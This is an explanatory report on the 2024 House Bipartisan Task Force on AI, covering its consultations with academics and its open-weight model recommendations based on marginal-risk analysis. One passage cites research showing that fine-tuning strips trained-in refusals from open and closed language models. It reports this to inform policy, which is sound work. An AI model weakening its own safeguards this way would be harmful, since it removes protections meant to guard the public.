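# Academic Input to the 2024 House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

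## The task force and its report

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence consisted of twelve Republican and twelve Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, who spent most of 2024 studying what Congress should do about AI. They met 25 times, according to the Ripon Society (2025), a Republican policy organisation, and published a 273-page report of findings and recommendations on 17 December 2024.

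The task force consulted university researchers, among other experts, but members of Congress and their staff wrote the report. Because the meetings left little public record, the only way to judge the researchers' influence is to compare what they had argued elsewhere with what the members recommended.

### Creation and mandate

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, announced the task force on 20 February 2024. Each appointed twelve members. According to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), the members were to explore how the United States could keep its lead in AI while Congress considered "guardrails" against current and emerging threats. They were to consult the committees of jurisdiction, the standing committees that handle bills on each subject, and write a report containing guiding principles, recommendations and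 "bipartisan policy proposals".

Before the task force, the House's work on AI was scattered. The American Action Forum, a think tank, was tracking 78 AI bills at the time, according to Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI*. The Senate had already held a series of closed-door "AI Insight Forums" in autumn 2023, which the law firm briefing *US House of Representatives launches AI Task Force* (DLA Piper, 2024) cited as background. *House Leadership Launches Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Computing Research Association, which represents academic computing departments among others, called the House "less organized" than the Senate, with seemingly every committee examining AI separately. It also noted that several members of the new group, including the chair, sat on the House science committee, which had been examining AI research for years. On this basis,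 the association predicted on the day of the launch, before any expert had spoken, that the research community "will be well listened to".

Party leaders in the House have long used task forces for problems like AI. *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (Oleszek, 1999), a short study from the Congressional Research Service, describes them as informal bodies that leaders find useful when a problem does not fit within one committee's boundaries. AI is clearly such a problem, since a bill on AI in medical devices and a bill on AI in lending go to different committees, whose members may never discuss them with each other. The 24 members of the AI task force came from 20 committees, including Judiciary, Appropriations, Ways and Means (which writes tax law) and Science, Space and Technology.

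A task force has this flexibility but lacks a committee's power to amend a bill, vote on it and send it to the full House. The AI task force could only make recommendations. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted at the start that the group would write a report but no legislation. Any recommendation would still need a sponsor, a committee willing to take it up, and votes in both chambers.

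### The two chairs

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair. Obernolte studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology, then earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a doctorate in public administration, according to *Jay Obernolte*, a profile by the technology policy think tank ITIF. He also founded a video game company. The Ripon Society describes him as the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, though he earned it in 1997, long before the current generation of systems. Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford, and in 2023 TIME counted only three members of Congress with a degree in that subject. In January 2023 he used ChatGPT to write a resolution in favour of regulating AI and introduced it unedited.

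Lieu had called for a dedicated federal agency with expert staff to regulate AI, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*, while Obernolte had left the question open. In September 2023 he said that Congress still had to choose between a dedicated agency and a "sectoral approach", in which each existing regulator handles AI in its own field.

### Frontier models, open weights and a dispute among researchers

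A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can write, answer questions and produce computer code, and its developer may not know in advance everything users will be able to do with it. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, until the model performs well. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify.

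Published model weights matter to universities because few can afford to train a large model. With the weights, a researcher can study a model's internal workings or retrain it for a new purpose without the developer's permission. People with bad intentions can do the same. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied.

Researchers also disagreed about which dangers deserved attention. Some stressed *catastrophic risk*, the chance that advanced AI could help someone build a mass-casualty weapon or that people could lose control of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academic computer scientists in the field, signed a one-sentence public statement in May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others stressed *present harms*, such as discrimination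 by automated systems, fraud, and fabricated sexual images of real women and girls. Two months before that statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors had answered an open letter about advanced AI by arguing that talk of hypothetical future systems drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing.

The disagreement is partly about evidence. Researchers concerned with catastrophic risk argue that society cannot wait for proof of an irreversible disaster, and that AI capabilities are rising too fast for laws written after the event. Their critics reply that present harms have countable victims, and that grand claims about AI's power make the companies that sell it look good. Many people worry about both, and the positions are not strictly incompatible, but they lead to different laws. People worried about catastrophe usually want the government or an independent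 body to test the most capable models before release, while those worried about discrimination can often begin with existing civil rights law and a regulator with the staff to enforce it.

### Closed sessions and open hearings

Members of Congress usually take evidence at a committee hearing, and House rules say a good deal about how that works. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out the rules as they stood a few months after the task force finished:

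- A hearing must be open to the public and to broadcasters. Committee members can close it only by a recorded vote, and only on narrow grounds such as national security.
- The chair must normally announce the date and subject at least a week ahead.
- Witnesses should, as far as practicable, submit written testimony, which the committee then posts online.
- Witnesses from outside government must disclose related federal grants and contracts from the previous 36 months, related foreign government money, and any position of trust in an organisation with an interest in the subject.

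That last requirement matters for academics, many of whom rely on federal grants. Committees generally print transcripts too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, although no rule requires them to. A reader can see years later what a professor told the members, what the members asked, and who was funding the professor's research.

A roundtable is less formal than a hearing. Invited experts talk with members, without the formal record that a hearing produces. The rules above govern committees, and Johnson and Jeffries had set up the task force outside the committee system. Its first meeting, in Johnson's office, was closed. Obernolte explained soon afterwards in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI* that he wanted members to feel able to ask questions "that might expose a little bit of hesitancy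 or ignorance". He expected other sessions to follow the traditional format of witnesses and formal questions. Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) put the total at 25 "hearings and roundtables" over ten months.

Obernolte's reasoning has some merit, since a member who has to perform for cameras in five-minute turns learns less than one who can admit in private to not knowing what a parameter is. Members of both parties praised the result. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told Bloomberg Government that he had created "a pretty collaborative environment", and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that Obernolte did not push his own conclusions. But the privacy also means there is no testimony to read, so an outsider cannot tell whether an argument in the report came from a professor, a company's lobbyist, or a staff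 member who already believed it.

### What the report contains

Jeffries and Johnson received the finished report on 17 December 2024. Its fifteen chapters cover government use of AI, federal preemption of state law (federal rules overriding state ones), data privacy, national security, research and standards, civil rights, education and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity, open and closed systems, energy and data centres, small business, agriculture, healthcare, and financial services.

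Accounts of the report disagree on how many recommendations it makes. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) gives 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. The report's cover letter gives 85 recommendations, and *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) repeats that figure.

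The report has no chapter on frontier models or catastrophic risk, so the members' views on extreme risks are spread across chapters on other subjects. For instance, the chapter on open and closed systems contains the recommendation to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, next to a recommendation that Congress focus on "demonstrable harms".

Seven principles stand ahead of the chapters. Put in plain words from the list in ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*, a summary by the American engineering society of that name, they tell Congress to:

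- work out whether a problem is really new, which the members called "issue novelty"
- encourage innovation
- guard the public against what AI can do wrong
- help government put AI to use in its own work
- leave regulation with the agencies that already oversee each sector
- move in small steps
- put people first when making policy

Several of these are uncontroversial. The ones on novelty, sectors and incremental action matter most, because Congress can use them to decide when to hold back.

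"Issue novelty" means asking, before writing a new law, whether AI has created a new problem or a new way of committing an old offence. DLA Piper reported that Obernolte used cybertheft as an example at the launch press conference. Theft by computer is already a crime, so he thought Congress should strengthen law enforcement and leave the offence as it is.

The sectoral principle leaves regulation to the agencies that already know each field. Obernolte pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, which he said had issued nearly 1,000 permits for the use of AI in medical devices, and to the agencies that oversee cars and aircraft. He called this "regulating outcomes, not tools", and he rejected both a new AI bureaucracy and a universal licence for AI. The approach suits AI that does a particular job in a particular industry. It is harder to apply to frontier models, which are not tied to one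 industry, because no American regulator in 2024 specialised in general-purpose models.

Under the incremental principle, Congress should avoid one grand framework, act in targeted steps, and review its policies as the technology changes. This differs a little from what Obernolte had promised in the Fox News interview, where he called a report that "details a regulatory framework" the group's "number one task".

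The timing gives some reason for caution in crediting such choices to the experts. Obernolte told Fox News that the members had already discussed licensing and sectoral regulation at their first meeting. They settled on the sectoral option, which he described as "what we've been doing so far". Expert advice may have strengthened that preference, or persuaded Lieu to accept it, but the members did not need experts to suggest the option.

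The February announcement had also promised bipartisan policy proposals, but the members endorsed no specific bill. Obernolte called the report "a giant to-do list for future Congresses", and the next Congress was slow to start on it. In Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (June 2025), Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, said that the earlier bills on its priorities had all been reintroduced in the House but that no committee had taken them up. According to the Office of Jay Obernolte, he has since released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, which would create a federal framework for governing AI, and has introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier risk, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members.

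### Who wrote it

Task force members and congressional staff, including committee staff, produced the report. In the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, Lieu described it as the result of "conversations with experts, extensive research, and analysis among Task Force members", and he thanked the staff for "tremendous" work running the group and creating the text. He also admitted the report's limits, saying "we don't know what we don't know".

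None of the experts who met the task force signed its report. Scientists on an expert panel normally endorse its report or dissent from it, but these experts had no such role. They could make a case, suggest a paper or answer a question, and the staff and members then decided what to keep. That material also had to be acceptable to both parties, in a group that ranged from Ocasio-Cortez to conservative Republicans such as Michael Cloud of Texas, so an argument could fail for reasons unrelated to its scientific merit.

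Appendix II of the report lists the task force's events and the experts who attended them. Being listed is good evidence that an expert had a chance to speak to members, but it is not evidence that the expert agrees with the report.

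## Which experts were consulted

Appendix II, where the task force recorded its events, lists 58 people under 16 headings. Nine of them, about 16%, worked at a university, counting colleges, university hospitals and university research centres as universities.

The share is hard to interpret because the members said they had consulted many more people than the appendix lists, and because university researchers also taught congressional staff in courses that had no formal connection with the task force.

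### The nine university-based experts

| Expert | Institution | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Soheil Feizi | University of Maryland | Computer science, including the detection of AI-generated content |
| Sorelle Friedler | Haverford College | Computer science, including fairness in automated decisions |
| Woodrow Hartzog | Boston University | Privacy law |
| Simon Johnson | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Economics, including the effects of technology on work |
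| Bradley Malin | Vanderbilt University Medical Center | Biomedical informatics, including the privacy of health records |
| Sara Murray | University of California, San Francisco | Medicine and the use of AI in hospitals |
| Jennifer Rothman | University of Pennsylvania | The law on using a person's name, image or voice |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | Physics, machine learning and AI safety |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | AI policy and national security |

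Five of the nine work in law, medicine or policy. None specialises in energy, agriculture or small business, although the report has a chapter on each. None of the 16 headings covers research funding, in which universities have the most direct stake.

The nine included a researcher on each side of the dispute over AI's catastrophic risks and present harms. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Friedler had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House document about discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms from automated systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Emily Bender, who are better known for arguing about these questions in public, were not among the nine.

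Each heading had between three and four experts on average. The nine university researchers could not have covered all 16 headings unless some came more than once, so at least seven sessions probably had no university researcher. Members at those sessions could still have heard about academic research second-hand, from a company scientist or a think-tank fellow.

### What counts as an academic

The 16% university share comes from classifying people by the post they held. Anyone can repeat this count, but the method fits some people poorly. Tegmark is an MIT professor who also runs an advocacy group. Toner's centre belongs to Georgetown, but it produces policy research for government and has little in common with a teaching department. If these two are not counted as academics, the share falls to 7 of 58, or 12%.

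The rule can also be too strict. It excludes two scientists at national laboratories, which are government-funded but whose staff publish research much as professors do. Counting them with all nine university researchers raises the total to 11 of 58, or 19%, so most of the people named in the appendix were not academics by any reasonable definition.

That does not necessarily mean the task force neglected academics, because there is no correct share of professors. A bank's engineers may know more than any professor about how the bank uses AI to catch fraud. Professors are more valuable on questions in which companies have a financial stake, such as whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Counting names also gives equal weight to a professor who spoke for two hours and one who answered a single question.

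### Missing experts and missing meetings

In the report, the members wrote that they had engaged over 100 experts, and they called the appendix a "full list". It is hard to see how both can be right, since the appendix has 58 names, which leaves at least 42 people unaccounted for. The larger number was not a slip, because Lieu and Obernolte repeated it in April 2026 when they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a package of more than 20 bipartisan proposals that draws on the report. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) refers to "more than 100 experts from industry, academia, government, and civil society".

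The number of meetings does not match either. Obernolte's total was 25, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, but the appendix has 16 headings. Part of the gap seems to come from meetings without outside experts. The first meeting was a discussion among members, and Obernolte told MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, about another at which members went through 13 AI bills they were considering supporting.

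If all nine extra meetings were internal, the 16 headings could be a complete list of the expert sessions. But that would make the number of experts harder to explain. To include more than 100 people, the 16 sessions would have needed an average of more than six experts each, nearly twice the average in the appendix.

The members may have counted people who never attended a session. Kudrin and colleagues mention that individual members gathered views on their own, citing Ami Bera, a California Democrat and doctor, who sent a request for information to healthcare organisations. Staff presumably talked to people too, and the House committees that the task force consulted have their own expert contacts. A professor could have influenced the report in any of these ways without being listed in the appendix.

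The unnamed experts could change the university share a great deal. Assuming a true total of 100, the share was 9% if none of the 42 unnamed experts worked at a university and 51% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely. If the unnamed experts had the same mix as the named ones, the share would be about 16%, but the public record is too incomplete to rule out a figure well above or below that.

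### What the sessions left behind

*Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (Frazier, Thierer and Patja, 2024) gives one participant's account of a session. Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, gave the interview within days of the report's release. He described closed-door meetings at which members sat, "in many cases, several hours to listen and have debates". These meetings were longer and less formal than the usual hearing, and his account supports Obernolte's argument that members would learn more in private.

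Thierer had urged the task force to override state AI laws through ceiling preemption, which prevents states from going further than the federal standard. The alternative, floor preemption, lets states add stricter rules to a federal minimum. He said he "got a very icy reception". Obernolte was interested and Lieu partly so, but few other members were, and the report recommended only a study of the question. Thierer called this "chickening out".

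Thierer's account needs some caution because he has a strong view on preemption, he was speaking from memory, and an automatic system produced the transcript. But he was admitting that he had failed to persuade most of the people in the room, which an advocate has little reason to invent, and the report's recommendation fits what he described.

Adam Thierer also gave public evidence to the House that year. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2024) sets out his views for a House oversight subcommittee hearing on 21 March, a month after the task force's launch. The eight-page statement is available on the committee's website, but outsiders have to rely on a podcast for information about his appearance before the task force.

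The Senate's 2023 AI Insight Forums were also closed, but the senators who ran them kept a better record. *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the policy roadmap that followed, reports that more than 150 experts took part, and its appendix lists attendees with links to their written statements. Readers can compare a professor's statement with the senators' recommendations. The House task force could have asked each expert for a one- or two-page statement and published the statements with its report, and members could still have asked naive questions in private.

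Obernolte told Fox News that he expected a more public phase to follow the private sessions, but the task force published no transcripts.

### University courses for congressional staff

Staff did much of the writing, so the people who taught them may matter as much as those who met the members. Several universities ran AI courses for congressional staff while the task force was working. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) described sessions that Princeton held in May and June for staff from Congress and federal agencies, and a meeting in Washington on 19 July between Johns Hopkins experts and about 50 congressional staffers.

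The best-documented course is the Congressional Boot Camp on AI, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence ran on its California campus from 5 to 7 August 2024. A House employee who accepts a trip from a private sponsor must get advance approval from the Committee on Ethics, then file the costs and supporting papers within 15 days of returning. The public can therefore see an hour-by-hour timetable for the Stanford course, with the speakers' names, but nothing comparable exists for the task force's own sessions. The larger Johns Hopkins meeting would have left no travel filing because it was held in Washington.

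Stanford University's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2024) and the papers filed with it show who attended from the House. A list from before the trip has 18 names, but the final list, dated 14 August, has 16. All 16 were staff, and no member of Congress attended:

- Eleven worked in the offices of individual representatives.
- Three worked for House committees: Homeland Security, House Administration and an Appropriations subcommittee.
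- Two worked for party leaders, one as a senior policy adviser to Johnson and the other as national security adviser to Jeffries.

Only two of the eleven representatives sat on the task force. Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, sent her legislative director, Nicholas Adams. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat whose district included Palo Alto, next to the campus, sent her health policy adviser, Jordan Brossi. The personal offices of the other 22 members sent nobody. The two leadership aides came from the offices that set up the task force. Committee staff helped write the report, but the filing does not show that any of the 16 worked on it.

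Senate staff attended too. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) reports 27 participants from both chambers, 13 from each party. That is close to the 24 in 2022 and 32 in 2023. Stanford began teaching congressional staff two years before the task force existed, so the course was not a response to it.

Much of the timetable matches the report's chapters, with sessions on healthcare, education, work, government use of AI, deepfakes, energy and climate, and national security. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, taught the basics of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. His colleague Rishi Bommasani, the law professor Mark Lemley and the privacy researcher Jennifer King spoke about governing them. The nine university researchers in Appendix II include none of these four,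 nor anyone else from Stanford.

The two sessions on foundation models took an hour and 45 minutes in total. Staff spent three hours on a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which they had to make decisions about using AI for national security. A session called "Mitigating Risk" covered problems such as biased data and the safety of driverless cars and autonomous aircraft. The published descriptions do not mention AI helping to make mass-casualty weapons or escaping human control, though speakers may have raised either subject.

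Under House rules, a sponsor that employs a registered federal lobbyist, such as a large technology company, can normally pay for House staff to attend only a one-day event. Universities are exempt from this restriction, so Stanford could host staff for three days, at a cost of about $1,618 for Adams.

Company representatives still took part as guests of the university. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, shared a session with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and a panel on business included people from Salesforce, Scale AI and Credo AI. Michael Kratsios, who spoke on that panel, would be hard to count as either an academic or a company representative, because he was a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, and also held a policy fellowship at Stanford.

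### Three traces of influence

There are no transcripts, so outsiders must judge a scholar's influence on the report from indirect evidence. They can check whether the scholar took part in a session, whether a chapter cites the scholar's work, and whether the text matches something the scholar had already argued. Each is useful, but none can prove that the scholar caused a passage to appear.

Members had a chance to hear the arguments of experts who attended a session, but Thierer attended one and lost on the issue he had come to discuss. Organisers may also invite a professor because they already like the professor's work, in which case the report would resemble that work even if the session had never taken place.

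Citations are a little more informative. Someone working on the chapter must have found the paper and thought it relevant, even if the scholars who wrote it never met the task force. But a writer may also cite a paper to support a conclusion they had already reached, and the footnote looks the same either way. A missing citation is even less informative, since a staff member can pick up an idea in conversation or on a course in California and use it months later without remembering its source.

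Matching text seems the most persuasive of the three, but it is probably also the easiest to misread, because ideas about AI policy circulated widely in 2024. For instance, some researchers argued that the government should judge open-weight models by their *marginal risk*, meaning the danger they add beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If the task force's report contains that idea, it may have come from those researchers. It may equally have come from the Commerce Department, which had discussed marginal risk in its own report on open-weight models earlier that year. The department could have taken the idea from the researchers, in which case they influenced Congress indirectly. Comparing the two reports would not show how much credit the researchers deserve.

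The members also had expertise of their own. Bera, a doctor, said at the Ripon Society's event that a hospital algorithm tested on patients in San Francisco might not work in a small rural hospital in Alabama. Medical researchers often make this point too, so a reader who found it in the report could not tell whether it came from Bera or from one of the academics on the list.

Influence can also run from lawmakers to experts. Thierer was delighted that the report favoured flexible, step-by-step rules and separated new AI problems from old ones, and he told Frazier that breaking the subject into smaller pieces had been his main recommendation in all his testimony to Congress. This may not show that his testimony shaped the report, because the same interview reveals that he had earlier publicised the views of Obernolte, the chairman who went on to lead the writing of the report. Thierer had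 written an article praising him for saying that regulators should look at what AI systems do and worry less about their inner workings.

The case for academic influence is stronger when several signs appear together, such as when a scholar attended a session, a chapter cites the scholar's work, and its wording follows an unusual argument that the scholar published before the task force met. The members' earlier views also matter. A recommendation that Obernolte and Lieu already supported in February 2024 is poor evidence of academic influence, however closely it matches a professor's paper. If a recommendation goes against their earlier statements, something else must explain it, and an expert's advice is a good candidate.

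Obernolte said at the Ripon Society's event that he was surprised to learn through the task force's work how many House committees have a part in regulating AI. He now wanted a select committee, a special body that the House can set up for a single subject, to coordinate them. He did not say who had taught him about the committees' roles, and he may have learned it from running a group whose members came from so many committees.

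## Open and closed models

In the chapter on open and closed systems, the task force members concluded that the government should not, at least for now, stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models. They based this decision on the idea of marginal risk. A team led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford had developed a method for assessing marginal risk early in 2024. The idea's route to Congress is fairly easy to trace because the Commerce Department had already taken it up and published its sources.

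### The four speakers

Nik Marda, Irene Solaiman, Tim Fist and Helen Toner, four of the experts in Appendix II, spoke to the members about open models. Only Toner had a university post. No transcripts are available, so their earlier work is the best guide to the arguments the members probably heard.

Marda worked for Mozilla, which develops the Firefox web browser. That spring, Mozilla had told the Commerce Department that debates about the safety of open models "should center marginal risk". Mozilla and Columbia University had also organised a meeting on openness, which led to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The paper includes a summary of the Princeton and Stanford method.

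Solaiman worked for Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main place developers share open models. In 2019 she was the lead author of a paper about the release of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. OpenAI was worried about disinformation, so it published four versions of increasing size over nine months and found no evidence of misuse in that time. Her 2023 paper on the "gradient" of release described a series of steps between a secret model and a fully open one. Developers could use the time between steps to look for problems.

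Fist, a think-tank researcher, had written mostly about AI chips, including export controls on them. Chip controls take effect before anyone trains a model, so they work the same way whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

Toner had contributed to both sides of the argument. She co-authored a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which researchers still cite for the worry that published weights help criminals and hostile states. She also gave detailed comments on the Princeton and Stanford paper before publication, and its authors thanked her by name. Her involvement with that paper is the most direct personal link between the university research on marginal risk and a session of the task force.

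### The members' argument

The members treated openness as a continuum. A developer can publish a model's weights but withhold the training data and code, and most companies that call their models open do roughly that. The weights matter most for safety, because a developer that publishes them can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it.

Anyone with the weights can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Most chatbots refuse dangerous requests only because their developers trained them to, and further training can undo this. The members cited *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the safeguards of both an open model from Meta and a closed one from OpenAI, sometimes when the user meant no harm.

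The paper is a clear case of academic work reaching the report, since six of its seven authors worked at universities and none appears in Appendix II. Its finding about the closed model complicates the argument for restricting open ones. OpenAI kept its model's weights secret and let customers fine-tune it on the company's own servers, but the safeguards still failed. A closed model is safer only to the extent that its developer monitors how customers use it and intervenes.

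The members found that open models encourage innovation and competition. A small company can adapt an existing model without paying to train its own, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone else. Academic researchers also benefit, because a company can retire a closed model at any time and make earlier experiments with it impossible to repeat.

These benefits have limits. Open developers usually do not see how people use their models, so they lose feedback that would help them improve. Published weights do little to answer questions about training data, such as where a model picked up a bias. They also do little to make the chip market less concentrated.

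The members concluded that the marginal risk of open-weight models gave "currently no reason" to restrict them, though more powerful systems might need a different approach in future. They made recommendations on demonstrable harms and weapons threats, and asked the government to keep monitoring the risks of open models.

### How to assess marginal risk

The method comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 23 others. Most of the 25 authors listed a university affiliation. The paper is dated 27 February 2024, a week after Johnson and Jeffries announced the task force.

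Earlier studies had often shown that an open model could do something dangerous and stopped there. A language model may describe a pathogen accurately, for instance, but so may an encyclopedia. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much extra harm results when a developer publishes the weights, and they divided the question into six steps:

- Name the threat, including who would carry it out and what resources they have.
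- Establish how much of this harm people already cause without open models.
- Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
- Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
- Consider how easily society could improve its defences.
- State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

They then applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse commonly associated with open models, and found that six left out at least part of the analysis. They noted that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it cannot show on its own that open models have made society less safe.

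Kapoor and colleagues found that the added risk from open models varied greatly between threats. They judged it small for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. For fabricated sexual images of real people, they found "considerable marginal risk". Open image models had made it easy for people with no technical skill to produce such images of a particular person, and many of these models were small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

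The method has some gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. The paper also leaves out scenarios in which AI escapes human control, which it calls speculative. Members who relied on marginal risk alone would therefore have had no answer to the researchers who worried most about catastrophe.

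### A worked example

Email fraud shows how the calculation works. The figures below are invented. Suppose a criminal sends personalised emails to trick people into handing over their passwords, spam filters stop nine out of ten, and one in ten of those that get through succeeds.

| Tools available | Emails per week | Emails past the filters | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and templates | 100 | 10 | 1 |
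| Closed model | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Open model | 1,200 | 120 | 12 |

The marginal risk of publishing the weights is two victims a week, because the criminal reached 12 with the open model and could have reached 10 with the closed one. An advocate of restrictions might instead count all 12, or the 11 more than with web search. The open model is slightly more useful only because no company can close the criminal's account.

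The open model's marginal risk is higher if the closed model's developer is good at catching criminals. If the developer held them to 300 emails a week, the closed model would lead to three victims and the open model's marginal risk would rise to nine. If better filters stopped 95% of emails, the marginal risk would fall from the original two victims to one.

Most disagreements about open models concern one of these figures. People who trust the safeguards on closed models tend to think open models add a lot of risk, while those who think anyone can get round those safeguards, as the fine-tuning results suggest, tend to think open models add little.

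The real figures are mostly unknown. One of the seven studies was a 2023 paper on this kind of fraud. Kapoor and colleagues found that it identified the threat clearly but contained little information about how well existing filters work and none about how open models might get past them. The table cannot be completed without that information.

Researchers had slightly better evidence on biological weapons in 2024. Two studies, one by the RAND Corporation and one by OpenAI, compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet, and neither found that the model gave a significant advantage in obtaining the necessary information. If a closed model adds nothing to web search, neither does an equally capable open model. But these findings apply only to the models of that time and only to obtaining information, and making a weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill.

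### From the universities to the Commerce Department

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to report on models with published weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, was responsible for the report. It published a request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 26 February, the day before the date on the Princeton and Stanford paper, and accepted replies until 27 March.

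NTIA received 332 comments. Its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024, used marginal risk as the basis of its analysis. An endnote on the origins of this idea quotes 17 comments that support the approach, including one from Bommasani and his colleagues, and cites the Princeton and Stanford paper. Elsewhere in the report, NTIA quoted the paper directly, attributing two of its points about the limits of open models to "some academics".

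NTIA acknowledged that it took the idea at least partly from the university researchers. The similar wording of the two reports would not have been enough to establish this.

Meta, Microsoft, GitHub and the US Chamber of Commerce, which also appear in the endnote, made the same argument as the researchers. Meta publishes the weights of its own models and had an obvious interest in a test that made restrictions harder to justify. One of its employees co-wrote the Princeton and Stanford paper, as did people from GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company. Academics also had an interest, since many of them need published weights for their research. None of this makes the argument wrong, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which was worried about open biological models, also cited Kapoor. But an official reading the comments would have found the same idea in submissions from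 professors, campaigners and companies, and would have had trouble saying who was most persuasive.

NTIA also changed the test. Its officials counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Open models pose more of the risk than comparable closed models do.
- Large general-purpose models pose more of it than smaller models or other technology, such as search engines.
- Future open models would add to the risk from the open models that people can already download.

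The last condition makes sense because the government cannot recall weights that are already on thousands of computers. But each new model raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of releases could add a great deal of risk even if each one adds too little to fail the test. NTIA gave a related warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

The idea of marginal risk could have reached the task force in other ways. Toner and Marda could have explained it in person. Bommasani and Percy Liang, another co-author, taught on Stanford's course for congressional staff a few days after NTIA published its report. Obernolte, the chairman, was also likely to be receptive, since marginal risk is a more exact form of the "issue novelty" test that he favoured. The researchers probably gave the members a method and vocabulary for a view he already held.

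### Whether the members read the evidence fairly

NTIA recommended that the government not restrict published weights "at this time". Its officials wrote that they did not have enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they would never be appropriate.

The members' phrase "currently no reason" fairly describes the recommendation. American law generally lets people publish unless the government can justify stopping them, so without a good case for a restriction, there is no reason to impose one. The members also kept the qualification about future systems. NTIA had encouraged a favourable reading too, by stating in the headline of its announcement of the report that it "supports open models" (NTIA 2024).

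The phrase overstates the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues had found that research was too weak to measure the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, and NTIA had found that models were changing too fast to tell whether the benefits outweighed the risks. But a reader of the House report could easily conclude that researchers had measured the risk and found it to be small.

The phrase also leaves out fabricated sexual images, for which the same method had shown a considerable marginal risk. The members could defend this omission in two ways. Most of the image models involved were too small to count as powerful models under the executive order, so NTIA's recommendation did not cover them. And despite the marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues did not think restricting general image models would work, because people already had copies. They recommended action against the images themselves and against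 models specially adapted to make them.

The members' version leaves out more about preparation. NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a threshold was crossed. An appendix has a sample decision grid for weapons, based on the level of education a person would need to make one with a model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the suggested response is to restrict either the models or the materials. If the same person needed heavily regulated materials, the suggested response is to do nothing.

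The grid was an illustration, and NTIA left the real thresholds to experts in each field, but it shows what a government would need to decide before a dangerous model appeared. The members also recommended monitoring, in much less detail, and advised concentrating on demonstrable harms. That combination is difficult to apply to published weights because, as NTIA had warned, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had released the models, when restrictions would do little good.

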